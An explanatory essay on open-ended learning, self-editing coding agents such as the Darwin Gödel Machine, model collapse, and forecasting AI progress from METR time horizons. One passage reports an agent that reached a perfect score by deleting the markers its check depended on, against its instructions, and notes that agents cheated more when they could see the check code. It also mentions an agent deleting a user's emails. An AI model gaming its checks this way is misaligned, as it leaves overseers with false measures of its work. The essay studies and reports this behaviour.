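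A task in XLand combines a landscape, a game and the behaviour of any other players. The software assembles landscapes from tiles and adds movable objects such as cubes and spheres. It builds goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, which it can combine using "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek needs only the "seeing" relation, because one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step on which it meets its goal.

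The software chose training tasks based on the agents' results, and kept adjusting how it generated tasks so that the agents continued to improve. This worked much better than drawing tasks evenly from the whole range. Stooke and colleagues trained several generations of agents, with each new generation first learning to imitate the previous one.

Points from different games aren't comparable, because a player might meet one goal immediately and another only near the end. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores on each task and looked at each agent's percentiles across tasks. An agent's 10th percentile, for example, is the rescaled score it exceeds on 90% of tasks. Low percentiles show failures that an average could hide.

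They also redefined the scale for each generation as the best known performance improved. If a task's scale runs from zero to the best known result, and that result rises from 450 points to 900, an agent that still earns 450 falls from 100% to 50%. Scores from different generations therefore form a meaningful curve only if someone rescores the earlier agents on the latest scale.

The final agents earned points on every test task that people could solve. They also did well at hide and seek and capture the flag, which were far from anything in their training. These results show considerable breadth but not mastery, since an agent needed only one point out of a possible 900 for a task to count. Stooke and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as generally useful rather than the best for any particular task.

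The evidence of levelling off is clearer for AdA, a later DeepMind agent that trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues report that its new abilities began to level off after about a month. They think it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended with ten times the compute. Larger networks and larger sets of tasks both helped agents handle a wider range of situations, so the limit came from the network as well as the task generator. Improvement in KataGo's 20-block network had similarly slowed while it still had plenty of new games to learn from.

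*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) explains why even billions of tasks may not be enough. A simulator with a fixed set of adjustable features can produce a vast number of tasks, but only within the domain its designers chose. A digital assistant trained in such a simulator would soon be out of date, because people keep asking for new things.

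### A language model that writes its own problems

A language model can generate tasks in a much wider domain, since it can write any problem that people can put into words. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model without giving them any problems. One copy, the challenger, wrote mathematics problems for the other, the solver. There was no answer key, so the solver's most common answer to each problem counted as correct. The challenger earned the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers matched that one. The solver then trained on problems of roughly this difficulty with GRPO, which can only learn from differences among a model's answers.

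The table gives average scores on a set of mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of model.

| Rounds of training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, which added 5.5 points to the smaller model's score and 4.2 to the larger one's. The next two rounds together added 1.0 and 1.3 points. Three rounds are too few to estimate a ceiling.

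Unreliable marking is one likely reason. As the problems became harder, the share of the solver's most common answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The challenger could keep writing problems, but the solver was learning from more and more wrong answers. POET avoids this difficulty because its physics simulator determines whether a walker has fallen.

### Why more solved tasks need not mean more general ability

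*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes ANNECS as a measure of how much interesting new content an algorithm generates. It is a poor measure of how able any single agent has become. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one run on its first 80 solved courses and found that they tended to specialise in particular kinds of course. In the extreme case, a run with 175 solved courses could have produced 175 walkers that can each cross only one.

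A walker that could easily cross any landscape would stop the count from rising, because every new course would be too easy to qualify. A flat count can therefore mean that a walker has mastered every landscape, that the generator has run out of new courses, or that the new courses are all too hard.

Jiang and colleagues propose a stricter comparison on a fixed set of tasks. One agent is more general than another if it reaches a required standard on more of the tasks, and does at least as well as the other on every task where the other reached the standard. Suppose an agent can do 40 out of 100 tasks, then learns 20 more and forgets 5 of the original 40. The number of tasks it has ever solved rises to 60, and the number it can do now rises to 55. But by this definition it has not become more general, because it does worse on the 5 tasks it forgot. The Craftax agents that stopped fighting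 once they had learned to enter the dungeon also lost an old ability while gaining a new one.

A forecaster could track general ability by repeatedly testing single agents on a fixed set of tasks they had not trained on. But scores on a fixed test have a ceiling, so the test works best alongside the count of new tasks, which has no upper limit.

### Slowing down with and without a ceiling

POET draws on a long tradition of artificial evolution. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn note in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) that such systems often settle early on a few kinds of organism and then produce nothing new. They argue that if the pressure to increase complexity weakens as complexity grows, complexity will eventually stop rising, however strong the pressure was at the start.

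Whether complexity stops growing depends on how the pressure weakens. If complexity C grows at a rate of 1 − C/100, it levels off at 100. If it grows at a rate of 1/C, growth also slows, but C has no upper limit. Starting from zero, C = √(2t), which reaches 100 at t = 5,000 and 200 at t = 20,000.

Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria allows a similar comparison in real evolution. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli*, which researchers move to fresh glucose solution every day. They freeze samples so that they can later grow evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors and measure relative fitness w, the ratio of the two growth rates. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) compared the formula w = 1 + at/(t + b), which has a ceiling of 1 + a, with the power law w = (1 + bt)^a, which has none. Here t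 is the number of generations, and a and b are fitted separately for each formula. When fitted to the first 20,000 generations, the formula with a ceiling underestimated later fitness, while the power law closely predicted the average up to generation 50,000. This is a good out-of-sample test, though only over a 2.5-fold extrapolation, and the power law must fail eventually because cells can't divide infinitely fast. The bacteria kept improving under the same conditions, so a long rise doesn't require an endless supply of new tasks. The smooth curve also gave no indication that, after more than 30,000 generations, one population would evolve the ability to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the solution.

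### Unpredictable products and predictable rates

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They start from Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition and assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave the product a lower probability. It follows that, whatever an observer knows today, the system will later produce things that the observer considers less and less likely. They conclude that people have limited ability to anticipate harmful products. With ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, people can at least expect the system to favour behaviour that earns a high reward.

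The derivation is valid, but it assumes an observer who stops learning at time t. By the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given product. The definition therefore implies that some distant products are hard to predict today, but it still allows good forecasts of the next few. The error could also rise so slowly that the increase hardly matters, as in the sequence that never reaches 2.

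A summary of a system's products may be easy to predict even when the exact products are very hard to predict. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses about 1 in 10^301. Yet the share of heads is typically within 16 percentage points of one half in ten tosses, and within 1.6 points in 1,000. The same contrast can occur in open-ended systems, although coin tossing is not one.

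*Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes how Rui Wang, one of POET's developers, would leave it running overnight and come in each morning without knowing what to expect. Yet the number of courses solved by the improved version rose almost linearly. One can prove this kind of regularity for Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches, where chance determines which switches are valuable but the right agent's useful information still grows in proportion to time.

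An open-ended system may still not progress at a predictable rate. The counts for the two versions of POET were similar at first, so extending the early curves would have given similar forecasts for both and missed the original's plateau. Knowing how little variety the original generator allowed would have improved the forecast more than fitting a better curve.

Rates may also differ between runs of the same system. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents look for food, reproduce, die, and leave behind texts that later agents can use and revise. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers traced the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation. Such explanations are useful afterwards, but a forecaster would need results from several runs to estimate how far a new one might depart from the average.

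A predictable rate is also of limited use for safety, because one dangerous product may matter more than many harmless ones. A safety test of today's products may not cover later ones, as Sheth and colleagues argue, but novelty alone doesn't make a system dangerous. POET could produce surprising obstacle courses forever without harming anyone, because nothing it makes can act outside the simulator.

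One of Sheth and colleagues' own examples is OpenClaw, an AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after its software condensed a long record and lost an instruction to ask first. This failure has little to do with novelty, since an agent that performed the same fixed task every day could fail in the same way.

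## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

POET keeps producing new courses, but the procedure that trains its walkers never changes. A coding agent is a language model with a harness that lets it read, write and run code. Because the harness is code, the agent can edit it. If those edits make the agent better at coding, they may also make it better at editing its harness.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from an extra testing tool depends on how its language model uses the tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a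 proof.

### Archive, parent, edit and test

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with an archive of one simple agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration adds at most one new agent to the archive.

The program first chooses a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a share α of its test tasks and has n working children, its weight is

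w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the program is about as likely to try the weaker one.

A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code.

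The program then tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent can still edit code, the program gives it 50 more, and in the main experiment the strongest agents get a further 140. The program discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps all the others, including those that did worse than their parents.

### The benchmark curve and the comparison runs

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects. Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

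A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Such a drop is expected when a program picks the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

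Many of the successful edits were ordinary engineering. Some let agents view selected lines of a file and replace text without rewriting the rest. Others had agents make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one, so some of the improvement came from using more computation per task.

Zhang and colleagues ran several restricted versions for comparison:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
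|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit could spoil everything that followed, and the system made little or no progress. Self-editing mattered less, since the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks when the first agent made every edit. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many edits and keeping a varied collection of results, which doesn't require an agent that gets better at improving agents.

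The remaining 40% may not all come from better editing skill either. In the full system, 51.3% of new SWE-bench agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the restricted version, where the first agent made every edit. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 usable agents against 26, which gives the full system more chances of finding a good one. But Zhang and colleagues report that gains in the restricted version tapered off quickly, so extra attempts might not have added much.

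The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing 41 usable agents would account for roughly $14,000. The compared runs therefore had the same number of iterations but different budgets. Each SWE-bench result also comes from a single run. On Polyglot, which is much cheaper to run, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 10-point lead there is probably not due to chance.

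*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement. Each generation has to be better at making improvements than the last, so that the same gain takes less effort or the same effort brings a bigger gain. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding score means better self-editing. A direct test of this assumption would give an early agent and a late one the same code to improve and the same budget.

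### What the agents could not change

The language model's parameters stayed frozen throughout, so the model was a fixed-function system inside a harness that kept changing. The benchmark also stayed the same, and the agents could not edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

To see whether the improvements depended on the model, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the finished harnesses. The harness developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness developed on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Because the gain from a harness can vary so much between models, it is hard to forecast what the same edits will add to the next one.

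Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run. They expect the frozen model to limit the system eventually and suggest letting future versions rewrite their own training procedure.

### Related systems and successors

Other groups have built self-editing agents with different search rules. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which appeared at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine and always builds on its best version so far. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a possible parent by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may still lead to excellent ones. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has the highest scores, as cited in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026).

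| System | Reported result |
|---|---|
| SICA | 17% to 53% in 15 iterations, on 50 SWE-bench problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 iterations, on SWE-bench subsets |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench problems |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems, 93.3% on Polyglot |

These results can't be read as a trend in self-improvement capability, because the systems used different language models. The Mendel system ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and its final score is hard to interpret without the same model's score in Mendel's starting harness.

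Some successors can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine jointly evolves the agent that writes solutions and the agent that reviews them. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent edit the procedure that generates later agents, and extends the method beyond coding. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

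Darzi and colleagues have measured most carefully how much such searches improve agents. They ran each method twelve times, gave every method the same number of test attempts, and scored the final agents on problems not used in the search. The starting harness was a prompt and a loop that wrote a solution, ran the tests and retried once. They compared Huxley-Gödel selection with their own method, which predicts from the text of an edit whether it is worth testing. They also recorded the best of 96 early edits, each at most two steps from the starting agent.

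| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Best early edit | Huxley-Gödel selection | Darzi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The gains over the starting agent are about 4 to 8 points, far below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain. The benchmarks and starting agents differ, so part of the difference may come from how much room each starting agent had to improve. The best early edit achieved between 40% and 67% of the gain from Huxley-Gödel selection, so long chains of edits added only a few points.

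### When a model learns from its own output

A system could change more than its harness by training its language model on text the model wrote. In R-Zero, one copy of a model wrote problems for another to solve. Most of the improvement came in the first of three rounds, and the answer key became less reliable in the later rounds.

A model trained on unchecked model output can also get worse, which is called model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a rare fact, and a successor learns from 200 of the model's texts. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 mentions the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. Even if the fact does appear, it may by chance be rarer or more common than before.

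If every successor mentions the fact exactly as often as its training texts did, the share of texts that mention it still drifts by chance over many rounds, until either all of them do or none do. The average share across many such chains stays at 1%, so 99% of them end with the fact lost. The same happens to rare gene variants in small populations. Larger samples slow the loss, and fresh human text can reverse it.

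Real training is more complicated than this example because a model can generalise and may relearn a fact from related ones. But the example shows why we shouldn't expect a model to improve by training on its own text without selection or outside evidence. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it can raise pass rates substantially because a checker separates correct answers from wrong ones.

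### Weak checking

A checker can be weak because it is noisy. If none of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 41 usable agents were any better than the first, and each had an independent 20% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best would still score a little over 30%. A score of 50% is well beyond that, but a gain of a few points on such a test could easily be luck.

A checker can also measure the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to reduce a fault in which Claude wrote out invented tool results instead of running the tool. The software added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, and the check treated those markers in Claude's own text as evidence of an invented result. One agent reduced the fault somewhat and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2.0 after two edits without fixing the fault. It removed the markers the check relied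 on, although its instructions said not to change them.

The agents could not see the check's code while they edited themselves. When they could see it, they cheated in this way more often. A capability curve from a run with such cheating would rise quickly to the maximum score, and a forecaster would have to read the code to see that the curve was misleading.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a deeper problem with checking, which they call the verifier gap. A new concept may be useful only for questions people cannot yet ask, so no existing test can measure its full value. They suggest that an open-ended system would need to keep some ideas that currently look useless. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does this to a limited degree by keeping low-scoring agents that may have better descendants.

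### A fixed space of solutions

Cao and Yang also attribute stalled progress to the vocabulary gap. They argue that current systems mostly recombine concepts that people have supplied, whereas major discoveries often require new ones, such as negative numbers or entropy. By their definition, a new concept is worth adding if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of tasks by more than the concept itself adds, and makes it possible to solve some tasks that previously required more search than was available.

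Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment that measures the gap. They mention a partial exception, DreamCoder, which saves recurring fragments of its programs as functions for later use. But DreamCoder works within a formal programming language on a fixed set of tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents write Python, which can express any computable procedure, so the system has no fixed space of solutions in the strict sense. In practice, it is limited to programs that a frozen language model is likely to write. POET's walkers faced a similar limit, because their short legs restricted which courses they could cross even when the generator could produce any landscape.

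The two explanations imply different remedies. If weak checking is holding a system back, larger and more accurate tests should restart progress with the same model. If the model's range of ideas is the limit, better tests will only confirm that performance has levelled off, and a new model should raise it.

### The simplest equation for feedback

A simple model of improvement that feeds on itself is

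dA/dt = kA^p

A is the system's ability to do research, t is time, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent p determines how strongly ability affects the rate of improvement. If A rises by 1%, that rate rises by about p%.

More capable systems do more research, which raises p, but improvements tend to get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, which lowers it. If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p equals 1, A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A would reach infinity in a finite time. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

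For p = 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) if A starts at 1. For other values of p, it is

A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1−p))

The table uses k = 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 4 years | 9.00 | 54.6 | diverges at 2 years |

After three months, the largest and smallest values differ by only about 3%. For short times, A is approximately 1 + kt + pk²t²/2, so p affects only the last and smallest term.

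A forecaster also has to estimate k, which makes p even harder to determine. If A doubled over a one-year record, all three values of p can fit, with k at 0.83, 0.69 and 0.59. Halfway through the year, the curves put A at 1.46, 1.41 and 1.37, which would be hard to tell apart with a measurement error of 5%. Three years from the start, they put A at 5, 8 and 68, and the last curve becomes infinite about five months later.

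Real records have two further problems. Developers keep adding staff and computers, so progress can accelerate even if AI contributes nothing to research. The value of p also depends on how one measures ability. If A grows exponentially, p is 1, but on a logarithmic scale such as Elo ratings, the same progress has a constant rate, so p is 0. A benchmark percentage is an even worse measure because it cannot exceed 100%, so one can infer almost nothing about p from the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%.

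### Estimating the strength of the feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids fitting p to a short curve by estimating the links in the feedback loop separately. In this loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. In the paper, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles if better algorithms halve the compute needed.

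They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if A's percentage growth rate rises as A rises, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held constant. This is the case p > 1. In their basic model,

p = a + bc

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on further discoveries, b is the effect of AI capability on discoveries, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Each is a percentage change in one quantity per 1% change in another. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1, so acceleration would depend on the contribution from AI.

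To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

- **Return to research:** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1 between the two growth rates.
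- **Capability from better algorithms:** A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the index, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
- **Research from greater capability:** Nobody has measured this well, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each additional point on the index. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

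Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Engineering is also just one part of research. But the 9% per point is an average over the whole period, and they expect each additional point to have a larger effect than the last.

The threshold is also uncertain. In one cited estimate, algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, and the conclusion would reverse. If research effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%. The calculation therefore shows which measurements matter, but it is only weak evidence about which side of the threshold AI research is on.

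### Evidence from AI laboratories

Developers report that AI does much more of their research work than it did a year or two ago. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

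OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A later OpenAI chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

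These figures mostly measure how much researchers use AI or how much code they produce. More code need not mean more discoveries, and higher spending shows that researchers expect a benefit but not how large it is. Anthropic's September 2026 index of AI-led research measures progress more directly, and it showed no sustained doubling of the pace. Even a doubling would not have shown that p is above 1, because additional staff and computers could also have caused it.

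AI agents working alone have achieved less. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the agents started from a highly optimised version. With budgets of up to $10,000, they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Further improvements were hard for people too, taking them roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed.

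Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. The robot may quickly pick all the fruit it can reach and then be of little use until someone builds a taller one. A burst of progress after a new agent arrives could therefore look like the start of an acceleration but soon fade.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way for a burst to end. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast.

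Shortages of chips, data or money could also weaken the feedback. Revenue from better AI could strengthen it by paying for more computers, although the calculation of the 15% threshold leaves this out. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, does not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An AI company could narrow the uncertainty by randomly giving its researchers one of two successive models and comparing how much useful research they complete. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 on the index, so researchers with the newer model would have to be 15% more productive for the feedback to sustain itself, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

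## The trend across successive frontier models

If AI is speeding up its own development, the leading models should improve faster from one release to the next. METR's time horizons are the best-known record of that pace and cover models from GPT-2 (2019) to those released in 2026.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It combines how long skilled people need for each task with how often each model succeeds at it.

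To get the human times, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one attempt of one hour and another of four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically has about four attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable measurements, METR uses an expert's estimate.

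The model then attempts the same tasks, using a harness that METR has adjusted on a small separate set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current number of runs as six per task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the marking. For each model, METR fits the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

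where p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable model generally has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so

h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 320 minutes and β is 0.6. The formula gives it a 65% chance of completing a 160-minute task and a 35% chance of completing a 640-minute one. Its 80% time horizon is only about 65 minutes.

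A horizon of 320 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

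METR's human times also describe people new to a project, such as freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time.

### A trend made of different systems

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is an observed trend and not a product of the formula.

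This line connects different systems, unlike KataGo's curve. The release date stands in for growth in compute, data and other inputs, and for new methods such as training models to reason.

The doubling time therefore depends on how fast the inputs grow. Suppose the horizon is proportional to training compute. If developers double their compute every six months, the horizon doubles every six months too. If budgets tighten and compute doubles only once a year, the horizon takes a year to double, even though each unit of compute is as useful as before.

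Progress can also speed up without faster growth in compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Extending METR's trend line assumes that money, chips, new methods and AI's help with research will together keep growing at the same rate.

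### Forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T days, it should reach

320 × 2^(365/T) minutes

a year later. The result depends heavily on which models one uses to estimate T.

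| Models used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast for November 2026, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The 93-hour forecast is nearly five times the 19-hour one. Starting in 2024 gives more weight to current training methods but leaves fewer models. The whole set of new measurements contains only 11 models that were the best of their time.

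The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

The starting point is uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which would spread the faster forecast over 49 to 211 hours and the slower one over 10 to 44 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate of the model's horizon to 293 minutes and would reduce every forecast in the table by about 8%.

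### Measurements since then

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A doubling every 89 days would have produced a time horizon of about 9 hours by then, and a doubling every 196 days about 7 hours. METR's estimate is about 12 hours. METR had published both doubling times before it tested the model, so this is an out-of-sample test, and the faster trend came closer. But the test covers only ten weeks, and 12 hours is just inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.5.

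In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If a model completes nearly all of these tasks, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, and a few failures can change the estimate greatly.

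The task suite limits the time horizons METR can measure, although a horizon can in principle rise indefinitely. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so models with 40-hour and 93-hour horizons would both complete most of the suite, and METR could hardly tell them apart. Even the 19-hour forecast lies above the range that the suite can measure reliably.

METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026, almost exactly a year after the release of Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

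Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend on tasks that a program can mark may therefore be of little use for predicting performance on other tasks.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If that refers to a 50% success rate, it matches the 37-hour forecast. But Todd made his estimate by converting scores on Anthropic's own capability index into hours, which assumes that the old relationship between scores and time horizons still holds beyond 16 hours. METR's measurements could not confirm this.

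### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that growth might already be slowing. Besides their product of two sigmoids, they fitted a single sigmoid to the same METR data:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, which they place on 6 June 2025. The exponent is zero there, so the denominator is 2 and the horizon is γ/2, half the ceiling.

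METR's old measurements allow a rough estimate of that horizon. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and doubling that gives a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The fitted sigmoid may not pass exactly through that line, but even if it were 20 minutes higher on 6 June, the ceiling would be only about 4 hours.

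Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours is about three and a half times this ceiling. Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks, which raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 5.3 hours, still less than half the measured value.

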